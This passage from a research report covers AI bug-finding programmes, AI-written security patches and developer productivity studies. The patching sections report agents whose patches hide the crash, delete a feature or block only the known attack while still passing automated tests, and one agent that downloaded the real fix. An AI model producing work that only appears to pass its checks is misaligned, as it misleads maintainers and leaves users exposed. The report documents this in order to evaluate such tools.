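The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, which gives what Anthropic calls a true positive rate of 94.2%. Maintainers would accept a smaller share as new vulnerabilities, because the figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers won't fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also gives the firms the most serious candidates first, so the rate for the 31,590 they had not reviewed could be quite different.

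Fewer than a third of the 6,009 confirmed findings had been reported through the firms. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms haven't had the capacity to report many confirmed bugs. The delay therefore comes from reporting bugs as well as checking them.

The firms also corrected some of Claude's severity ratings. They agreed exactly with 88% of 1,868 ratings, but kept only 170 of the 302 critical ratings. They lowered most of the others to high and 14 to low.

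In October, Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The total fell to 3,225 in November, after Anthropic discovered that many reports duplicated its own earlier findings and removed them, along with some withdrawn findings, from the count. The drop suggests that about a third of the unreviewed reports were repeats or retractions, and some maintainers had probably already spent time reading them.

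### Why outsiders could not check most of the findings

The most persistent critic of these totals is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and a week after Glasswing began, Garrity searched the CVE catalogue for its results. He found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers or people working with them, 28 of them in Firefox. Only one, in the FreeBSD operating system, was explicitly attributed to Glasswing.

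Anthropic withheld the details to protect users. If it had described thousands of unpatched bugs to prove its claim, attackers could have used the descriptions. The software industry's convention is to publish a vulnerability 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a ledger of hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but anyone who later receives the text can recalculate the code and check whether it matches. The ledger can therefore prove that Anthropic had written down a particular finding before it published the details. It can't prove that the bug is real, serious or new.

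When Garrity returned to the ledger in November, it had 7,349 entries, but Anthropic had marked 1,654 of them as duplicates, withdrawn 419 and listed only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity said that 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings looked like "a staggering failure".

Anthropic counted 629 patched bugs, almost three times the 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. Another 4,866 entries were marked as reported, which brings the ledger's total to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports in Anthropic's total. About 400 patched bugs must therefore have been marked only as reported, most likely because the period for keeping their details private had not ended. The true repair rate is low, but Garrity's figure greatly understates it.

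On the other hand, the figure of 629 may overstate what Anthropic achieved. It includes any patch that appeared after Anthropic's report, and someone else's report could have prompted some of those. In June, VulnCheck found that maintainers had patched several bugs in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. In one OpenSSL case, the security company Aisle had found the bug and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

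Garrity also counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic by November and found that attackers were known to have used only two of them. He took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because we would also expect few attacks if maintainers fixed the bugs before attackers found them. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells information about vulnerabilities.

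Some of the fixes were valuable. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to make a fake banking site look genuine. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw.

### Why so few were fixed

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were recent, some projects fix bugs without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include bugs that had been patched.

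Recent reports probably still lowered the November figure. The ledger had 2,096 entries marked as reported in September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and 4,866 in November. If Anthropic updated the ledger as it sent the reports, more than half of those 4,866 were less than two months old.

Companies fixed vulnerabilities in their own code much faster. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. Customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks, with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the speed to customers repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Customers could also choose which bugs to fix, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the view that the shortage is of people with the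 time and authority to change the code.

A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-editing program, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that speed, one person working full time would need 8 to 16 years just to read the 31,590 candidates that the outside firms haven't reviewed.

### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried sending far fewer reports. The title of the article by Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, which announced the pilot on 17 November, gives its conclusion. The pilot, called Codename MDASH, covered six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news story, describes how it worked:

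1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the projects and produced thousands of raw findings.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed the duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a specific fix for each real problem.
4. The team sent the maintainers 99 private reports, each with a suggested fix.

"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so at most one raw finding in 20 became a report. The rest could have been false, duplicated or too minor to report.

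By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release, so most users of these projects were not yet protected. The other 44 vulnerabilities include any that maintainers rejected, as well as those still waiting for a fix.

The manual checks took about two days per project. That is about one person-hour per report if one person did the work, or nearly seven if all seven researchers spent two days on each project. Either is manageable for 99 reports, but checking tens of thousands would take tens of thousands of person-hours even at the lower figure.

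A Netty maintainer agreed that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck and said fixing them depends entirely on maintainers' limited time. The ImageMagick maintainer said the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

The pilot's results are encouraging but don't show how much the suggested fixes contributed. No comparable projects received the same checked reports without fixes, so the checking alone may account for most of the benefit. The six projects had also received money from GitHub's fund for open-source security, and their maintainers may have had more time or interest than most maintainers.

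### Who pays for triage

| | Patch the Planet | Anthropic's open-source scanning | MDASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of count, 2026 | August | 2 November | 15 November |
| Projects | 70 | 680 | 6 |
| Reports | 2,036 | 5,087 | 99 |
| Reports per project | 29 | 7 | 17 |
| Fixed | 466 | 629 | 55 |
| Share fixed | 23% | 12% | 56% |
| Who checks reports first | Trail of Bits | Outside firms for 37%, maintainers for 63% | GitHub and Microsoft |

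Trail of Bits and Microsoft have their own staff check the model's findings before sending them to maintainers. Anthropic uses outside firms for this check, but by November it had sent nearly two-thirds of its reports to maintainers without it. This saves Anthropic money and gets bugs to maintainers sooner, but volunteers then have to deal with the false positives.

Anthropic had the lowest share of its reports fixed even though it sent the fewest per project, so the number of reports alone can't explain the difference. The age of its reports explains part of it. The other two programmes checked every report and often supplied a patch, which probably explains some of it too. The programmes differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor matters.

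The work of reviewing findings seems to be shifting further towards maintainers. OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October, delivers findings that nobody has reviewed, and it has sent curl 45 reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the projects with the least help. Google's OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, has an engineer review each AI-written patch, at least during its trial.

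In August, Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, and some of it will go to patching (TNW, 2026). The credits presumably pay for the use of Claude, so they would help a maintainer who wants a model to draft patches but wouldn't pay for the hours needed to review them.

### What a seller's total leaves out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft sell AI models, so they have good reason to publicise large numbers of bugs. Anthropic announced the 500 vulnerabilities on the day it launched Opus 4.6. Microsoft introduced a new security model, MAI Cyber 2, alongside the MDASH results.

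This doesn't make the totals false, and Anthropic's dashboard is unusually detailed. It includes the low number of patches, and its ledger marks duplicates and withdrawn findings that the company could have left out. But the totals omit information that a buyer, or someone judging the benefits of AI, would want. None of the three programmes gives the cost per fixed bug, including the hours maintainers spent on reports that turned out to be wrong. None tests the same code with a rival's model or an older one, so the totals can't show how much of the work needed the newest models.

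The most important missing figure is the share of reports that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 3,635 "acknowledged" reports are only those that got a reply from a maintainer, who may have rejected the report. The dashboard for Patch the Planet combines reported and confirmed bugs in one category. Maintainers can supply the figure themselves, as Stenberg did for curl, whose team confirmed only a few of OSS Scanner's reports as vulnerabilities. One project can't represent all 680, but curl's result is a reason to treat a 94% true positive rate as an upper limit on the share of reports a typical maintainer would accept.

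## Tests of whether AI-written patches work

Some of the scanning programmes sent maintainers a patch with each bug report. This saves a maintainer time only if the patch is correct or its mistakes are easy to see. Researchers have measured how often AI gets patches right by giving AI agents known vulnerabilities and checking the patches the agents wrote. Published success rates range from 26% to 97%, and much of the difference comes from how strictly the researchers checked.

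### What a correct patch must do

A correct patch meets four conditions:

1. It stops the known attack.
2. It removes the underlying cause, so that other attacks on the same mistake fail too.
3. It adds no new vulnerability.
4. The program still does everything it should.

A computer can rerun the test case in seconds to check whether a patch stops the known attack. It is much harder to check that the patch also stops other attacks and doesn't break legitimate uses of the program, because nobody has a complete list of either.

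*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that passed the easy check and failed the harder ones. The vulnerability was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language that translates a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments (the values the function works on), the translator should pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

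mruby's developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value really was a list. This blocked the known attack, but the translator still made its mistake. A similar operation on arrays could still read the wrong memory. If the value happened to be a list, the program mistook it for the full set of arguments and gave a wrong answer without any error message.

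An agent can also stop an attack by deleting a feature. In another of their cases, an agent stopped a crash in nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, by removing the whole block of code that read the details of encrypted connections.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the contest in which an agent had found and patched the SQLite vulnerability a year earlier. The seven finalists' systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Security experts wrote 63 vulnerabilities for the final and planted them in real open-source projects, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The bugs were new, so models could not have memorised the fixes.

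DARPA reported that the finalists found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. These are combined totals, so a vulnerability counted if any of the seven systems found it. FuzzingBrain's system, which came fourth, found 28 vulnerabilities, including six that nobody had planted.

The 43 patches had passed automatic checks, which can miss mistakes. Shen and colleagues cite a later analysis of two strong systems, including the contest winner's, which found that between 16% and 38% of the patches they wrote for these bugs were wrong, even though the systems could pass every automatic check. Some of the 43 would probably have failed a careful review.

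After the contest, finalists reported 83 real vulnerabilities in projects such as Android, Linux and SQLite. By February 2026, one finalist, FuzzingBrain, had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 as real bugs and fixed 36, or 58% of those reported. That is close to the share fixed in GitHub and Microsoft's MDASH pilot and far above Anthropic's 12%. The team checked each crash before reporting it and often proposed a patch. However, it did not publish how many of the 36 fixes used its patches, so the result is better evidence that AI can find bugs than that it can fix them.

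### Ten agents and 63 crashes

Team Atlanta, which won the contest, later tested ordinary coding agents on the same 63 planted vulnerabilities in 24 projects. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes the ten set-ups, which combined four agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, with five models available in February 2026.

Each agent received the project's code, an input that crashed the program and a log of the crash. After the agent wrote a patch, the system applied it, compiled the program, ran the project's existing tests and replayed the crashing input. If any step failed, the agent could read the error and try again, with three attempts in total. Google's CodeMender runs much the same checks before an engineer reads its patches.

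The researchers then reviewed all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them. They found 145 that were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The best set-ups fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities correctly, and the weakest fixed about 36. In a 2025 test on the same vulnerabilities, Claude Code with an older model had fixed 33.

The automatic checks could not have shown which agent set-ups were better. About 80% of the passing patches from the best set-ups were correct, compared with about 60% from the weakest. But these rounded figures imply that similar numbers of patches had passed, roughly 56 from the best and 60 from the weakest.

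The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of mistake. Some patches are in more than one row.

| Mistake | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed what the program does | 55 | Adds a necessary check, then skips later steps that should still run |
| Hid the symptom | 38 | Enlarges a memory buffer and leaves the wrong calculation in place |
| Check too weak | 28 | Limits a memory request but still allows a huge one |
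| Misused a function or type | 15 | Relies on a length that the attacker controls |
| Wrong kind of defence | 15 | Restricts a dangerous feature that it should switch off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Reasonable but imperfect |

The most common mistake was a change in the program's behaviour. A project's own tests should catch this, but they missed it in these 55 cases, probably because few projects test every unusual situation near a bug.

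Team Atlanta also found that it could reduce these mistakes by collecting several agents' patches for the same vulnerability and having a model choose one. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as those from the best single agent, and three candidates were usually enough. This supports Google's method for Chrome, where a critic agent chooses among several drafts.

Each set-up ran only once, so differences of a few patches between agents could be due to chance. The evidence of improvement since 2025 is stronger, because even the weakest set-up beat the earlier result. Meta (2025) cites an even earlier Google system that fixed 15% of a different set of crashes.

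### Stricter automatic tests

Few projects can have several experts read every patch, so researchers have also tried to build better automatic tests. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real bugs from 84 projects. The researchers ran the AI patches against the tests that maintainers often add when they fix a bug.

One of the bugs was in the programming language PHP. PHP's maintainers had fixed it by correcting the faulty logic. A patch could instead return an error whenever the input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke legitimate uses. Both patches passed PHP's existing tests, and only the maintainers' new test distinguished them.

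Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%. The researchers called a patch that hides a crash but leaves the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it makes people think the problem is solved.

The study also found that a test can overstate or understate AI's ability. Agents sometimes found the answer rather than working it out, and one with web access downloaded the real fix within its first four steps. The test also failed one correct patch because the agent had added its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' file. Instructions on how to build and test the code raised the success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, so a poor set-up can account for part of a low score.

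Shen and colleagues set a harder test with 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, choosing bugs whose cause was not in the code listed in the crash report. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' published fixes, which suggests memorisation. They therefore moved each old bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. To check each patch, they attacked the patched program with many variations of the original attack and compared its output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched copy.

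The three best agents stopped the original attack in over 97% of cases but solved only 57% to 59% of the tasks. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

These scores probably understate how well AI would patch typical bugs, because the researchers left out the bugs whose cause was easiest to locate. But when they reviewed patches from two of the agents by hand, they found that about 7% of those that passed even this test still left part of the bug's cause in place.

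### 1Password's six complex vulnerabilities

The least favorable result comes from a study that the password-manager company 1Password published on 6 August 2026. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested AI-written patches for six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software: Copy Fail in the Linux kernel and one each in Chrome, the email server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, and the AI tools Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

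All six bugs became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each fix had to cover several files, functions or code paths. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet said the team wanted bugs severe enough that a defender in a hurry would turn to a language model.

The researchers used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at their default settings. For each vulnerability they wrote nine prompts, some with wrong or incomplete information. They ran each prompt as a single attempt, as repeated attempts with feedback from a checker, and as free exploration. Running each combination 20 times produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix.

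The same two models did most of the grading. Each patch received one grade from the model that wrote it, working in a fresh session, and one from the other model, and the researchers averaged the two. A patch counted as clean only if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability without wrongly changing the program. The table combines figures from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) with the breakdown in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

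| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open | 49.3% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the vulnerability open and added a new one | 2.2% |

Altogether, 53.9% of the patches left the vulnerability open, added a new one or did both. More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, for example, a user's text could reach a component that runs it as a command. The models often neutralised certain characters in the text, but an attacker might find others that work. The safe fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

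Each attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11, but someone still has to work out which patches are clean. The researchers argue that for complex vulnerabilities, judging a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing one. If so, AI patches for such bugs would save little expert time even at a much higher success rate.

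### Why one side reported 26% and the other 86%

On 15 September, Trail of Bits replied with a post, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. As Wheeler summarises it, the company objected that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or barred them from testing, and that the models ran only at default reasoning settings. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied attack, after leaving out those that seemed to use the real fix.

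Neither company was a neutral judge. Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, and the 1Password paper used two patches from that programme as an example of AI's limitations. According to *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026), everyone who wrote the 1Password paper had come to the company from Trail of Bits.

The 86% figure measures only whether a patch stopped the attack that the researchers supplied, and it is based on about half of the patches in the study. The 26% figure is the share that met all four conditions for a correct patch. The AI patch for mruby would count as a success under the first measure and a failure under the second. Trail of Bits accepts that 86% greatly overstates how often the patches fix the bug.

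Other tests found the same kind of gap, although the stricter check differed in each.

| Test | Passed the basic check | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, best set-ups | about 89% | about 71% |
| Northwestern study, newest Claude model | about 90% | about 61% |
| Shen and colleagues, best agent | 97% | 59% |
| 1Password, both models | 86% (Trail of Bits' count) | 26% |

The objection about misleading prompts is fair, but those prompts may not explain much of the low score. According to 1Password, the share of clean patches was 15% with incorrect information and only 31% with guidance the researchers had carefully checked. A Japanese news story on a revised edition of the paper, 山下's *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (2026), gives 24.7% for prompts that suggested no fix and 7.4% for prompts that suggested a plausible wrong one. However, a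 hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), quotes the August paper's rate with correct guidance as 65.0%. If that figure is right, bad guidance caused much more of the failure.

The grading is a more serious weakness. flyingpenguin accuses the company of deceiving the public, but its best evidence is a set of problems that the researchers disclosed. The models' grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, the official fix used as the answer key contained a small error, which the kernel's maintainers soon corrected. Of 783 AI patches for that vulnerability, 248 repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in only 24. If the 224 missed errors all counted as new vulnerabilities, the overall share of patches that added one would rise from 4.5% to about 8%.

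The graders also marked as clean many Chrome patches that only moved the use-after-free to another place. Both mistakes made AI's patches look better than they were, so the true share of clean patches could be below 26%.

The study also did not ask human engineers to patch the same vulnerabilities under the same conditions. People's first patches are often faulty too, as the kernel's official fix for Copy Fail was. Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that a growing share of security patches in general later turn out to be incomplete or open to a bypass. The 26% is therefore evidence against merging AI patches for complex bugs without review, but it cannot show that AI is worse than people at fixing those bugs.

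The company published all the patches for others to check and acknowledged that its set-up may have limited the agents. In October it revised the title to restrict the claim to complex, novel vulnerabilities, but it kept the 26.0% figure. CyberScoop notes that the study left out newer models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best agent in the test by Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and still failed about four tasks in ten.

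Wheeler, who wrote the Open Source Security Foundation's guide, considered both the study and the reply to it. The guide warns developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. Wheeler expects AI to do well when a fix changes only one line or a few neighbouring lines, and worst when a fix is complex and requires knowledge of the particular project. Wheeler limits this judgement to the models of 2026.

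Anthropic, which commented on the study, told 1Password that checking should rely on running the patched program and that experts should remain the final reviewers. Chrome's developers already review the patches their agents draft. A volunteer without time to review patches might merge any that pass the project's tests. In Team Atlanta's comparison, between one in five and two in five of the patches that passed were wrong.

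## Studies of how much more developers produce with AI

A project can fix more bugs because each fix takes less work or because its staff spend more time on bugs. A count of fixes doesn't distinguish between the two, and both seem to have happened at Firefox. To measure AI's effect on productivity, or output per hour of work, researchers need to record hours as well as output and estimate what the same people would have produced without AI.

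Some researchers have run experiments that randomly assign when developers may use AI. This is the best way to isolate its effect, but the experiments have been small. Others have analysed records of developers' work kept by companies and code-hosting sites. Those records cover thousands of people, but the developers chose when to start using AI, so other differences between them can be mistaken for effects of the tools.

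### METR's trial of 2025

The best-known experiment ran from February to June 2025 at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who had worked on their mature open-source projects for an average of five years. They chose 246 real tasks from their own work, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

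Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. With so few developers, the size of the slowdown was uncertain, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%.

This result is out of date, because the models were much weaker than those of late 2026 and the developers had only moderate experience with AI tools. The trial is still strong evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time, even on work they have just finished. That is a reason for caution about any estimate of AI's benefits based on users' own reports.

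### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results but describes them as an unreliable guide to AI's effect.

The second trial included ten developers from the first and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time the returning developers took by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, it estimated a cut of 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the data don't rule out AI having no effect. The returning developers' interval also overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial.

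The trial's main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because it would have barred them from using AI on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose half of a developer's tasks go no faster with AI and the other half go ten times as fast. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half to an experiment, the results will show that AI has no effect.

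METR cut pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, which probably made the problem worse by putting more people off. Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on something else, so they found it hard to report how long either had taken.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower limit on the true speed-up, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It called the data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". That seems right. Developers who turn down paid work to avoid giving up AI clearly value it, but the developers in the first trial wrongly thought AI was speeding them up.

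### What METR has published since

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. It asked them about speed and value separately, because AI can lead people to quickly do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one.

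The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey's three questions about the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspected that even these lower figures were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains in value of tenfold or more, but the researchers could see public results from only two of them and were confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to do so.

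METR then ran an experiment in which every participant used AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants all had the same task, speeding up a program that adapts an AI model, and eight hours of active working time. Each was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

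Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding back the tasks that suit AI best. But the result compares two AI models, so it cannot show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. Unlike many development tasks, this one also had a clear measure of success, the program's running time, which an AI agent can check after each change.

METR has also assessed whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

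METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment. It also measures how quickly AI models improve, which is only loosely related to how much ordinary software developers produce.

### A company that ordered developers to double their output

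In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company emailed its developers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which sells a customer support platform, paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so the researchers regard its results as close to a best case.

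The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing AI users directly with non-users would have been misleading, because the people who adopted AI early already produced far more than their colleagues.

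Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, a rise of 30%. Colleagues whose use of AI hasn't changed go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The method's estimate of AI's effect is then a rise of about 18%, because 1.3 divided by 1.1 is 1.18.

The method assumes that, without AI, the output of developers who started using it would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Before they started, their output had not been rising relative to their colleagues', which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. For instance, a developer might start using AI and working longer hours in the same month.

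The average developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the order went out, but each developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. This difference may arise because productive people find more uses for AI.

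The researchers estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Output rose steeply across the whole company in early 2026, including among developers who apparently weren't using AI. AI may have caused some of this shared rise, for example through better tools that reached everyone at once. The lower figure assumes it caused none of the rise, and the higher figure assumes it caused all of it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure was clearly distinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that AI raised output, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

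The records suggest that the gain didn't come from developers meeting a management target without doing more useful work, for example by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. After the researchers allowed for other changes, bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. But they couldn't tell how many of those fixes repaired old bugs and how many repaired mistakes in new AI-written code.

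The company's average monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, not counting staff time.

### What happened to review at that company

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI tools do more of the reviewing.

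| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

About half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comment, both before and after. Reviewers wrote about as many commented reviews a month as before, so almost all their extra work went into approvals without comment. The researchers also compared similar changes by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to being merged.

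Despite the lighter review, developers did not undo more of their changes. A revert is a pull request that removes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise for individual developers after they started using AI. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging an AI-written change.

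These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are weak evidence about security, because developers revert changes when they notice problems quickly. Vulnerabilities often go unnoticed for years, as curl's did, so a company that merged many new vulnerabilities in 2026 could still have a low revert rate. With less human review, developers are also less likely to notice mistakes.

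Human review of AI-written code also appears to be thinner at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, although this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. On the most heavily automated accounts, the rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% on those accounts in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so some of their owners probably never reviewed much.

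Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could have been chance. This may help explain why the developers in METR's first trial, who worked on mature projects, got slower, while some earlier experiments on small, isolated tasks found that AI made people 21% to 56% faster. Firefox, curl and the Linux kernel all date from well before 2022, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to writing new code for them. The study did not measure finding bugs in old code, which is a different task.

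### From lines of code to software people use

Merged pull requests benefit users only when they reach them in a working program. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through each stage from writing code to releasing software. It combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

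The researchers studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which dates from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task on their own and submit a finished pull request.

They paired each developer who adopted a tool with someone who was similarly active on the same date one year earlier. Activity had to match because people often try new tools when they are busy and would be producing more anyway. They used the previous year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. Then, for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed, they compared how far each person's output had moved from its earlier average.

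As a check, the researchers applied the same method to tools that don't use AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account without AI features, had no lasting effect on output. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% increase. Docker may make people more productive, but even if the whole increase came from busy people adopting tools, the same bias could explain only a small part of the gains from AI agents.

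| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
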